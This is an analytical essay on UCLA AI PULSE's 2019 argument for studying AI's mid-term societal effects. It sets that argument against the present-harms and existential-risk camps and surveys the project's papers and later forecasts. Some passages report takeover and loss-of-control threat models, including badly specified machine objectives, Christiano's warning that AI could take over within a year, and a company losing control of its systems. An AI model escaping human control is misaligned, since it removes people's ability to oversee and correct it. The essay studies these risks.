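# UCLA AI PULSE's "Strategic Context" Framing and the Split Between Near-Term and Long-Term AI Concerns

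## The two camps of 2019 and the UCLA project

AI PULSE is a project on artificial intelligence (AI), law and policy at the School of Law of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On February 8, 2019, four of its members, Edward Parson, Richard Re, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, published *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, an essay on how researchers and commentators divide their attention among AI's possible effects on society. They wrote that much of the existing work fell into two clusters. The larger one concerned AI systems already in use or about to be, and problems such as biased decisions, threats to privacy and unclear legal liability. The other concerned the risk that AI far more capable than people could threaten human survival or autonomy. Their own interest was in the middle range, where AI would have effects larger in scale and scope than those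 of applications at the time, but people would still largely control its development and deployment.

By 2016, two camps were arguing in public over which cluster of problems deserved money and attention. The present-harms camp gave priority to the first cluster and the existential-risk camp to the second. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists," but conceded that the labels were generalizations, since some AI experts support both claims. Baum's groups are also somewhat broader than the camps, because they include people whose goals don't imply any particular worry about society. Many presentists were computer scientists who simply wanted to work on existing systems, and some futurists simply wanted to build a machine with general intelligence.

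Both attitudes have a long history. In 1965 I. J. Good, an early AI researcher, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. Baum traces the presentists to the AI winter, the lean period that followed the failure of early predictions of human-level machines. Most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks, and some came to fear that working on anything more ambitious would hurt their reputations. The argument revived after deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, began to produce striking results and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book got the long-term view taken seriously, and a backlash soon followed.

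### The case for present harms

The best-known statement of the backlash appeared in *Nature* in October 2016. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, and Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, had helped organize four White House workshops on AI that summer. In *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that hospitals and courtrooms were already using autonomous systems, but researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on the people subject to them. Meanwhile, hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, above all a superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity.

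Crawford and Calo illustrated what they thought such debate was missing with a machine-learning system that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it told doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the "required further care" records from which the system learned. Finding the fault meant examining the hospital's admission rules as well as the algorithm. Crawford and Calo called this kind of inquiry social-systems analysis and wanted it at every stage, including the decision whether to build a system.

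Crawford and Calo also stressed who bears the harm. They cited a ProPublica investigation, which found that software widely used by judges to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. That finding was less settled than their article suggests. Northpointe, the company behind the software, published a rebuttal and ProPublica answered it, an exchange that Parson and colleagues cite in their notes. Crawford and Calo's general complaint does not depend on this case, though. They objected that companies could test AI on the public without sustained research on "medium- or even near-term effects." Some of their questions already went beyond individual biased decisions, since they wanted studies of how driverless cars would affect congestion, employment and public transport.

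Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, shared the priority for different reasons. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," Ng told a San Francisco conference on March 9, 2016, as reported in Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In an interview the year before, quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng had explained that overpopulation on Mars might become a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, but nobody can do anything productive about it today, and that the same was true of AI turning evil. Ng also wrote in a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom." Ng did take job losses seriously, and suggested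 a basic income or paying people to study, which Ng thought the United States might accept more readily.

### The case for existential risk

Bostrom argues that humanity could lose its whole future if people badly specify the objectives of a machine much more intelligent than they are. They may be unable to predict what the machine will do or to undo the result, so it makes sense to look for a solution well before anyone can build such a machine. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the problem of badly specified objectives in 1960, and it was still unsolved.

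The argument draws much of its force from the premise that all human lives count equally. If they do, then arguably so do the lives of people not yet born, who could greatly outnumber everyone now alive. On this view, a small probability of losing all those lives can outweigh a certain but limited harm today. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias in sentencing also leads some futurists to disregard it, because the bias may have little effect on the distant future. Baum sets the threshold for attention at "some nonzero probability." Taken literally, that would include almost any imaginable catastrophe, so the argument is stronger with some positive reason to think the danger is real. Bostrom tried to supply such a reason by explaining why machine objectives go wrong.

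### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not share Bostrom's alarm. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted the 92.5% who chose more than 25 years or never as unworried.

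The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Etzioni's figures would also have supported the opposite headline, since 75% of his respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

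They mainly argued that the case never depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, being near. Bostrom had declined to argue that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence." They added that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away, and that confident dismissals of a technology can prove wrong. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine," and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a November 2 response, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left their remaining differences for time to resolve.

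Dafoe and Russell were right on the point in dispute. A survey about dates cannot show that experts see no danger, and a danger may be worth preparing for whatever its expected date. But their reply does little to answer Ng, who doubted that anyone could do useful work so far ahead. Their comparison with climate change is weakest on Ng's point. *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019), by Parson and two Canadian computer scientists, Fyshe and Lizotte, later made the same comparison and noted that scientists know much more about the long-term behavior of the climate than anyone knows about that of AI.

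### The Collingridge dilemma

Ng saw no point in acting before anyone understood the problem, while Crawford and Calo wanted action before society built AI any further into everyday life. Each position reflects one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. Later they can see the harms, but by then businesses and users have an interest in the technology as it is and resist changes. Los Angeles, for example, was already full of cars when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the city's smog to their exhaust in the 1950s, so any remedy had to contend with an established industry and the cars already on the road.

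Parson had worked on this problem for years before turning to AI. He holds a chair in environmental law at UCLA and has written a book on the protection of the ozone layer. In a 2019 interview with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute*, he describes his background as mainly in environmental and energy policy. He came to AI through a broader question from that work, that of how societies can get the benefits of a technology and limit its harms.

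Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) rejects the most extreme form of the dilemma, that adequate control is impossible. Regulators did eventually clean up cars, and civil aviation has been very safe for decades. Control has been harder where scientists discover an unfamiliar mechanism of harm in something already in wide use, or where the harm depends heavily on how people choose to use a technology. It has perhaps been hardest with technologies so diffuse that nobody can say where they begin and end, and Parson put AI among these. One remedy he proposed was to make disciplined speculation respectable in risk assessment, so that experts could ask how people might want to use a new capability before they had data on its use. The UCLA project can be read as an attempt to do this for AI.

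### The gift, the workshop and the papers

The money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization whose main funding partners were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In May 2017 it recommended a gift of $1,536,222 to UCLA School of Law. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* (2017) lists the gift under "potential risks from advanced AI" and states that Parson and Re would use it to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops. Solow-Niederman and Zeide held fellowships in the program when the essay appeared. The Program on Understanding Law, Science and Evidence (PULSE), which UCLA had founded in 2009, hosted the project.

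A funder concerned with advanced AI thus paid for a project that chose the middle range. This was consistent with the gift's stated subject, "governance and policy issues related to advanced artificial intelligence," which specified no time horizon. In an announcement on UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy* page, Parson described the planned work as an inquiry into "so-called transformative AI." Parson and colleagues explained the choice by two criteria, which they called "loose and provisional." They looked for questions where their experience with law and other technologies would be useful, and for important areas that others were studying less.

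In May 2018 the project held a workshop called "AI in Strategic Context." The strategic context is the setting in which those who develop and deploy AI make decisions, including their interests, capabilities, information and dealings with other decision-makers. The organizers asked contributors to step a little outside their disciplines and to speculate more than they would for scholarly peers. The February 2019 essay introduces a collection of seven of the resulting papers, on subjects from autonomous weapons to the politics of genetically modified organisms. UCLA Law (2019), in *UCLA Law's PULSE Program Launches Platform for AI Scholarship*, announced the project's website on March 12 with "eight pieces," which matches the seven papers plus the introduction.

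The project published only briefly. *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*, a collection in eScholarship, the University of California's open-access repository, holds 18 AI PULSE papers, all from 2019 and 2020. It is unclear whether UCLA ever formally closed the project. The law school's website still described it in the present tense in 2026, but UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution* names another body, the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, as a main driver of the school's work on AI. The project's funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

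### Three texts, three strengths of claim

Parson and his co-authors argue for the middle range in three places, and the differences in wording matter. Their case in the February essay is modest. They say they leave the two ends of the range to others "because so much excellent work is already being done" there. They call both ends emphatically important and never rank the middle range above them.

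In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, Parson, Re, Solow-Niederman and Zeide (2019) write that mid-term effects "may be of greatest importance," given how likely and how large the disruptions could be and how much early action could influence them (UCLA Public Law Research Paper No. 19-45). The copy in the University of California's repository has the essay's opening paragraph in place of this abstract, so readers who find the essay there will not see the stronger claim.

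The third text, dated September 26, 2019, introduces the results of a Summer Institute on AI and Society, which brought 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students to Edmonton that July with support from AI PULSE and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte describe attention to AI's effects as "bi-modal," with a peak at each end and a "disturbingly empty" middle, and they cite both the February essay and Baum. They also offer an explanation that the essay only touches on. They suggest that philosophers and technical AI researchers are often comfortable with speculation and so are drawn to the long-term end, while researchers in most other disciplines disapprove of it and keep to what they can observe. They admit that this is "a little glib." They think early action in the middle range could do unusual good, though they do not call that range the most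 important of the three.

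## The case for studying the middle range

### Where the range begins and ends

The argument starts from how people used AI in 2019. Firms built it into products for customers they could identify. It helped or replaced people who already made particular decisions, such as drivers, pharmacists, stockbrokers and lawyers, and organizations that society treats as single actors, such as corporations and courts. Parson and colleagues call this arrangement a "social and historical contingency." Firms put AI into existing roles because they could sell those products soonest, which is no reason to expect later systems to stay in those roles. Similarly, factory owners at first put electric motors where their steam engines had stood, and only later redesigned the factories.

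Much of the work on present harms also assumes that identifiable people and organizations decide how AI is used. A court can ask who is liable for a bad diagnosis because an identifiable doctor, hospital or manufacturer contributed to it. Parson and colleagues think AI can grow beyond the control of such decisions because it has no clear boundaries, connects to many other technologies and could speed up research in other fields. They compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. These features show only that AI could grow beyond the control of present decisions, and Parson and colleagues claim little more than that.

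Their scale criterion follows from this. The near term ends where AI's scale, scope and integration outgrow the decisions that identifiable actors make now, which could happen in three ways. AI might do work that resembles an existing function, but on such a scale that the people now in charge lose power or take on different aims. It might bring under deliberate control outcomes that nobody now decides, because they emerge from markets, social norms or dealings among states. The price of wheat is an outcome of this kind. Or AI might do things that nobody does today, perhaps because no one can imagine them or carry them out. The authors attach no example to this last form, and it would be hard to find one. The project did return to the idea of replacing markets, in a thought experiment that appears in eScholarship's *Breakdown by Item for September through December, 2024* under the title *Max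 – A Thought Experiment: Could AI Run the Economy Better Than Markets?*

AI in the middle range is not self-directed, and people still largely control its development and use. This condition sets the range's upper boundary. Parson and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell how much control people really have in a given application. The condition matters to their case because they hold that AI can do harm on a very large scale while people remain in charge. For example, a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would want obedient AI.

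Neither test includes a date, so the middle range could begin early in one field and late in another, even though the authors often call it "medium-term."

"Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context" sketches five areas in which AI's effects might appear. AI might coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any present company. It might take over parts of the work of legislatures, agencies, courts or elections. It might disrupt competition, in business and elsewhere, and shift power among individuals, companies and public bodies. It might give people stronger means of influencing one another, and the targeted political messages of 2016 were an early sign of this. Such influence could serve psychotherapy or healthier living as well as propaganda. The paper also mentions new religions, noting that someone had already founded a church centered on AI. Finally, AI might change how people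 understand themselves and their societies, for instance if convincing fakes weakened the shared beliefs that democracy and markets depend on.

Parson and colleagues do not presume that these changes would be bad. They expect the first effects of commercial AI to be mostly beneficial, because people generally buy things they want. That reasoning weakens as the effects spread to people who had no part in the sale, and it does not apply to government uses. A company may care about its product's wider effects but lack the knowledge or authority to manage them. Someone then has to act on a larger scale, perhaps a regulator, or governments, companies and professional bodies together.

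### From navigation app to city-wide system

The fullest example comes from a working group at the 2019 Summer Institute, whose discussion Parson and colleagues summarize. A navigation app looks for the route that minimizes one driver's travel time. By the scale criterion it is near-term, because it advises an identifiable person on a decision they already make. But when many drivers followed the same advice, they took the same shortcuts and brought traffic to residential streets, although nobody had decided that those streets should be busy. Planners who design streets and signals knew this kind of problem well, but until then nobody had connected it with navigation apps.

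The group then imagined a complete urban mobility system that would run the traffic signals and coordinate private and public vehicles, with and without human drivers. The distribution of traffic across the city would depend on an objective that somebody had chosen. Such a system crosses the lower boundary of the middle range because it centralizes control over an outcome that used to emerge from thousands of separate choices. It stays below the upper boundary as long as people set the objective and can change it.

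A system designed only to minimize travel time would give no weight to quiet streets, and would send any number of cars down a residential street to save a few seconds. The group found several other values at stake, including safety for pedestrians and drivers, and access, meaning who gets priority on the road. Cities now manage access with simple tools such as toll lanes and right-of-way for emergency vehicles. The system would also affect how police departments use their officers and, more surprisingly, could affect the budgets of local governments that depend on traffic fines.

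Parson and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which institutions often serve purposes that appear nowhere in their official missions. The American military, for example, has long given training and life skills to young people from disadvantaged backgrounds, and may do less of this if working with AI requires recruits who already have more education. Such purposes are hard to write into a formula because they are vague and people may disagree about them. The traffic case also has a more hopeful side, because a city-wide system could protect quiet streets if its designers included them in the objective, while separate apps that each serve one driver can do little for them. The group itself produced a mock press release for an app that instead picks the route that demands the least mental effort from the driver.

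### How much the authors claim

In the February essay, Parson and colleagues claim that the middle range's possible effects are "large and novel enough to require careful study," but not that this range matters most. They note that some researchers were already working in it, studying technical features that make AI systems safer or more dangerous. Others were working on job losses, social scoring and autonomous weapons, which are present concerns that would grow as the use of AI expanded.

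Parson and colleagues base the stronger claim in the SSRN abstract on how likely mid-term effects are, how large they are and the chance to influence them early. The case is strongest when these grounds are combined. Present harms are certain, but most are smaller. Human extinction would be worse than anything in the middle range, but it may be much less likely, and Ng doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so far in advance. A mid-term effect that was fairly likely, very large and still open to influence could therefore deserve higher priority than either. But Parson and colleagues offer no estimates, and a reader who gives full weight to future lives might still put extinction first even if its probability were very low.

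### Why researchers avoid it

In the same abstract, Parson and colleagues make a more substantial point about methods, which underlies the suggestion that speculative disciplines go to the long-term end and empirical ones to the present. Researchers who study present harms can examine a record, as ProPublica did when it compared the software's predictions with what defendants went on to do. There is no such record for superintelligence, but theorists can stipulate a machine with certain abilities and deduce what would follow. They assume that the machine's abilities would matter far more than the laws, markets and politics around it, so they can leave those out.

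Neither approach works well in the middle range. The events have not happened yet, and society would still shape them too much to be ignored. A forecast of the city-wide traffic system would have to cover who owns it, how it makes money and whether residents can vote out the officials who approved it.

This account explains well why the work is hard. It is less certain that the difficulty keeps researchers away, since the authors surveyed no researchers. They compare people who study AI to the blind men in the Buddhist parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and take it for the whole. The comparison applies to the authors too, because they chose the middle range partly because expertise in law and policy would be useful there.

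### Studying decisions

They propose studying the decisions that shape AI. People decide to develop a capability, to train and test it, and to deploy it for some purpose in some setting. For each decision, a researcher asks who makes it, what they want, what they can do and how others will respond. This approach is attractive because researchers can already observe much of this. Nobody can inspect the AI systems of 2040, but the rivalry between two states or a company's need for customers may well last until then.

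The interests involved go well beyond profit. Parson and colleagues pointed out that in 2019 several leading AI companies were rich enough to pay for research far from any product, and they had to attract scarce researchers who also cared about science and technical virtuosity. Chinese firms worked under varying degrees of government influence, and one major developer was a nonprofit. Other people want fame or political power, or want to hurt a rival. A method that begins with motives can therefore address intentional harm as well as accidents.

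The seven papers in the collection were a first trial of this method, and the one that takes it furthest is about war. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, ask whether a state can make a believable threat with weapons that cost it little to use. A state that threatens war may be bluffing, and its opponent cannot see how much it really wants the thing in dispute. In their model, a challenger is willing to fight if

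*pv* − *c* > 0,

where *p* is its probability of winning, *v* is the value it puts on the prize and *c* is its cost of war. Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and *v* is 100. At a cost of 70 the result is −10, so the threat is a bluff. At a cost of 20 it is +40, and the challenger would fight. States have traditionally shown that they are serious by doing something a bluffer would find too expensive. They mobilize an army, or they station a small "tripwire" force where an attack would kill its soldiers and so draw their country into the war.

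Autonomous weapons lower *c*, the cost of war, for a strong state facing a weak one that can do little to strike back at its society. Sterbenz and Trager predict that such a state will be able to make credible threats with less costly signals, since its opponent knows how easily it could carry them out. They also expect it to make threats over minor disputes that were not worth a war before. Tripwires will seem excessive, so it will rely more on its reputation for following through. That can make war more likely, because backing down would damage either side's reputation. Between states that can devastate each other, autonomous weapons hardly lower the cost of war, so the old signals remain necessary. A willingness to risk soldiers' lives becomes a stronger signal in these disputes as technology makes it less common.

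Researchers could check these predictions against future crises, but the predictions are fairly narrow. Sterbenz and Trager focus on a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that does not, and such a lead may not last. Their evidence that attackers would lose few people also comes from an earlier technology, remotely piloted drones. The United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

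Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to those who would govern AI. No existing agency has authority over some problems, such as technological unemployment. AI also changes faster than agencies can write rules, and governments do not want to hold back innovation while competing with other countries. Marchant concluded that comprehensive regulation would not come "for some time" unless a disaster prompted it. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, so in Europe the forecast held for about five years.

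In the meantime, Marchant expected most governance to come from soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. The worst actors can ignore soft law, so Marchant looked for institutions with power over AI developers. Insurers could make a risk-management program a condition of liability coverage, as some had done with nanotechnology. Journals and funders could require compliance, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it. Marchant also wanted a committee to coordinate the many overlapping codes, but left open who would pay for it.

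Lempert, who directs a center for long-range policy at the research organization RAND, looks as far ahead as 2050 without making a forecast. *Bezos World Or Levelers* (Lempert, 2019) describes two possible futures. In Bezos World, present trends continue until machines do all the work and a small number of people own them. In Levelers, named after a political movement of the English Civil War, AI lets independent workers do without large firms. A few people who wanted to make a car could use AI to find partners with the right skills, then rent a factory to build it. This scenario draws on the economic idea that firms exist largely because arranging complicated work through separate contracts is expensive, and AI could reduce that expense.

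Present trends lead toward Bezos World because of the incentives of those who develop AI. Companies want control over their workers and want customers to make choices that are good for the company, while researchers prefer algorithms that work without human judgment. Neither has much reason to build AI that helps people work out their own goals. Lempert takes an alternative from public planning, where some software compares options under several views of the future and several sets of values. People who disagree about both can then still agree on what to do next. He suggests funding institutions that have an interest in building such AI, and trying it in a few industries. He admits that better algorithms would not be enough, and that a strong government might have to break up large concentrations of economic power.

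The other four papers cover a wide range of topics. Grotto, in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, draws lessons for AI from the earlier political conflict over GMOs, which ended differently in the United States and the European Union. Osoba argues that regions have distinct "technocultures" around AI, which will keep causing friction between their regulators. Panagia (2019), in *The Algorithm Dispositif (Notes Towards An Investigation)*, treats algorithms as devices that order relations among people and things, while critics on the left usually see them more narrowly as instruments of domination. Ram (2019), in *One Shot Learning In AI Innovation*, warns that systems able to learn a new category from a few examples could worsen existing problems of secrecy and bias.

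Ram's paper fits the middle range poorly, though Parson and colleagues never claim that all seven papers keep to it. Its main setting is criminal justice, where a one-shot system might help the police match a face or a shoe print. Police and courts already make these decisions, so by the scale criterion the subject is near-term. Yet Ram pays close attention to actors and their incentives. Developers rely on trade secrets partly because American law makes mathematical methods hard to patent. One-shot systems give them more to hide, because a system that learns from a few new examples also depends on what it learned earlier from thousands of others. A company could disclose its code and the new examples and still leave outsiders unable to understand the results. Ram suggests that grants and tax incentives could encourage developers to disclose more. The paper is thus a fair test of the method,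 which also works on near-term problems.

The method's results seem to depend on what researchers already know about the actors. Sterbenz and Trager used an established theory of how states bargain to make predictions. Marchant used experience with earlier technologies to make a rough forecast and a list of remedies. Lempert had no comparable theory of how whole economies reorganize, and offered scenarios that mostly raise questions.

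The method becomes harder to apply the further a study moves from present institutions. It begins by identifying actors, but the scale criterion places the middle range beyond the decisions that identifiable actors make now. Researchers can still apply it to the companies and governments that build and deploy AI, since these exist today and their choices come first. It is much less useful for studying an economy or a state that AI has already reorganized, where institutions that don't exist yet may make the most important decisions.

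## What the case asks of each camp, and how each can answer

Parson and colleagues make an argument that has awkward consequences for both camps, though they spell out only some of these and do not tell either camp to change its agenda.

### Rules that need a decision-maker

Most remedies for present harms begin with a decision. A plaintiff has to name who is at fault, a bias investigator compares decisions about different groups of people, and transparency rules give people the reasons for decisions about them. By the scale criterion, there may be no such decision to examine in the middle range. Parson and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about liability, bias or transparency rules. They say more generally that AI's unclear boundaries make it hard to define a regulator's authority, and that "the meaning of governance" may itself change.

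By their own account, the difficulty would probably be uneven. Some middle-range systems, such as the city-wide traffic system, would create a decision-maker where there was none. If that system filled a quiet street with cars, residents could at least ask the city how much weight it gave to quiet streets. Requiring the city to publish the system's objective might help them more than a right to sue, since no single routing decision would be to blame. Current rules look weakest where many separate systems interact, as the navigation apps did, and nobody chose the result.

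University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated and unsigned piece whose newest references are from 2020, makes a criticism that UCLA AI PULSE did not. It calls the focus on current applications "somewhat reactive." People widely accepted that biased algorithms and data privacy were serious problems only after well-publicized mistakes, such as racial bias in parole ratings and data breaches in a collaboration between DeepMind and a British hospital. As more important parts of society come to depend on AI, such mistakes will do more harm and be harder to repair. The piece proposes studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to follow from current research but not yet entrenched.

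The charge is fair for some of the camp's work. ProPublica could test the software that predicts reoffending only after courts had used it on thousands of people. The charge is less fair to Crawford and Calo, who wanted assessment to start with the decision whether to build a system at all.

### The answers of the present-harms camp

The near-term camp can reply that present harms are certain and fall on living people. Calo has written elsewhere of "numerous pressing challenges to individuals and society in the very short term," a line quoted in Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). Someone kept in jail by a flawed risk score needs help now, and researchers can check whether the help worked. This justifies a great deal of work on present harms, but it does not show that everyone should do that work, especially if some larger problem would be easier to prevent than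 to repair.

The systems people build and the policies they enact now may also last a long time. In 2016 a US government report found that some nuclear weapon systems still ran on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the Air Force plans to fly it through the 2050s. Baum imagines that if engineers fitted it with today's algorithms, those might still be in use decades from now.

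Policy can be just as durable. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that AI policy is still flexible because it is young, and that it will harden as interests form around particular ways of describing the problem. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policy's durability is a good answer to the charge of reacting too late, because a reaction to one scandal can set the rules for the next system. But bad rules also last, and a law written around individual decisions could still be in force when most of the harm comes from somewhere else.

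The camp's third answer is that speculation draws attention away from real problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Parson himself raised a version of this worry in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019). They warn that too much focus on a hypothetical super-AI can distract from nearer uses, and they include the middle range in what is neglected. They cite the February essay for this point, although it says only that researchers on immediate risks at first struggled to get as much attention.

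Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Those in the main groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

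The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction worry were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They mostly rose slightly:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
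|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the first of these effects, the rise of 0.18, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

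This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. It is less relevant to the complaints that started the argument, because Crawford and Calo were concerned about research, and Ng about where policymakers put resources. Money that a foundation spends on one kind of risk is unavailable for the other, even if readers worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions only once, after a handful of headlines, none of which was specifically about the middle range.

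### Good aims and the institutions around them

The existential-risk camp faces a different challenge. Efforts to make very advanced AI safe often try to build good aims or prudence into the machine itself. Parson, Lempert and colleagues observe that if this worked, which they call "a huge assumption," it would move the problem "out of the social and political domains entirely." They use this as an example of how much a technology's design can matter, against the common view in technology studies that social and political context usually matters more. They don't present it as an objection, but one arises when we ask what such a solution would leave out.

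If a machine faithfully pursues its owner's aims, the result depends on the owner, so it matters who owns it, how they make money and who can overrule them. These questions would be unnecessary if the machine's aims guaranteed a good result no matter who owned it. In 2019 the most prominent commercial systems belonged to companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Uber. Parson, Lempert and colleagues thought these systems served the company first and took account of users or drivers only as far as that helped the company.

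The rest of their paper, which came out of two days of discussion at the 2019 Summer Institute, shows how quickly the social questions return. They imagine a personal AI assistant that would bargain for its users, explain their legal rights and advise them as a wise friend might. The companies best able to build one also want to influence their users and collect information about them, and governments may want a back door. Developers have plenty of data on what people click and buy, but much less on what they value. Most of the assistant's benefits would go to its users, so it would not make its developers rich, and it is unclear who would pay for it. They cite OpenAI, which had recently adopted a for-profit structure because it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit.

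Such an assistant might also fail after a good start. An established company could drive it out of business by selling a rival at a loss, or investors could gradually shift its aims toward their own returns. The authors think advertising would not work as a source of income and suggest subscriptions, transaction fees or a cooperative owned by its members. These problems would remain even if engineers learned to give a machine exactly the aims they intended.

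The camp can fairly reply that good rules are not enough either, because even a well-governed cooperative would be dangerous if it ran a machine far more capable than its members and nobody knew how to specify the machine's objectives. It can add that it has not ignored institutions. As Baum notes, writers on long-term AI had already spent years on the danger that rival projects would cut corners on safety to finish first. The UCLA project, which Open Philanthropy funded, is also an example of the camp's work on institutions. The challenge therefore applies much more to a purely technical program within the camp than to the camp as a whole.

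### Extinction and the length of the middle range

The long-term camp's main answer is that extinction would be worse than any upheaval people could survive. Even someone who accepts this has reasons to study the middle range. People will design and build AGI during that period, so its companies, laws and rivalries will affect how carefully they do it. Stix and Maas add that earlier effects of AI can make a society more vulnerable to later dangers, and that some long-term researchers think AI well below human level could already be catastrophic. A government that used obedient AI to stay in power forever would also be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently cripple humanity even though people remained in charge. The extinction argument is therefore a better reason to rank middle-range problems than to dismiss them all. By that ranking, permanent dictatorship and careless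 competition matter far more than the future of traffic fines.

The camp can also answer that the middle range may be too short to be worth much study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Earlier in 2026, the group had judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the forecasters, had put only a 50% chance on such an AI arriving before 2029.

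They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, a wide range to base a forecast on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has gone further. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The same survey of opinion also includes a section on people who disagree, headed "There Are Many Skeptics."

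The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades because organizations have to change how they work before they can make full use of it. They also expect people to remain in control of AI. If they are right, most of the AI that today's researchers live to see will belong to the middle range.

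Both views could be right for a time, because one is mainly about what AI can do in a laboratory and the other is mainly about how fast the rest of society adopts it. The scale criterion depends on how widely people use AI, and the human-control condition depends on whether they still direct it, so some fields could reach the upper boundary before the lower one. For example, an AI company might lose control of its systems while most courts and hospitals were still using AI much as they did before. Those fields would then have no middle range.

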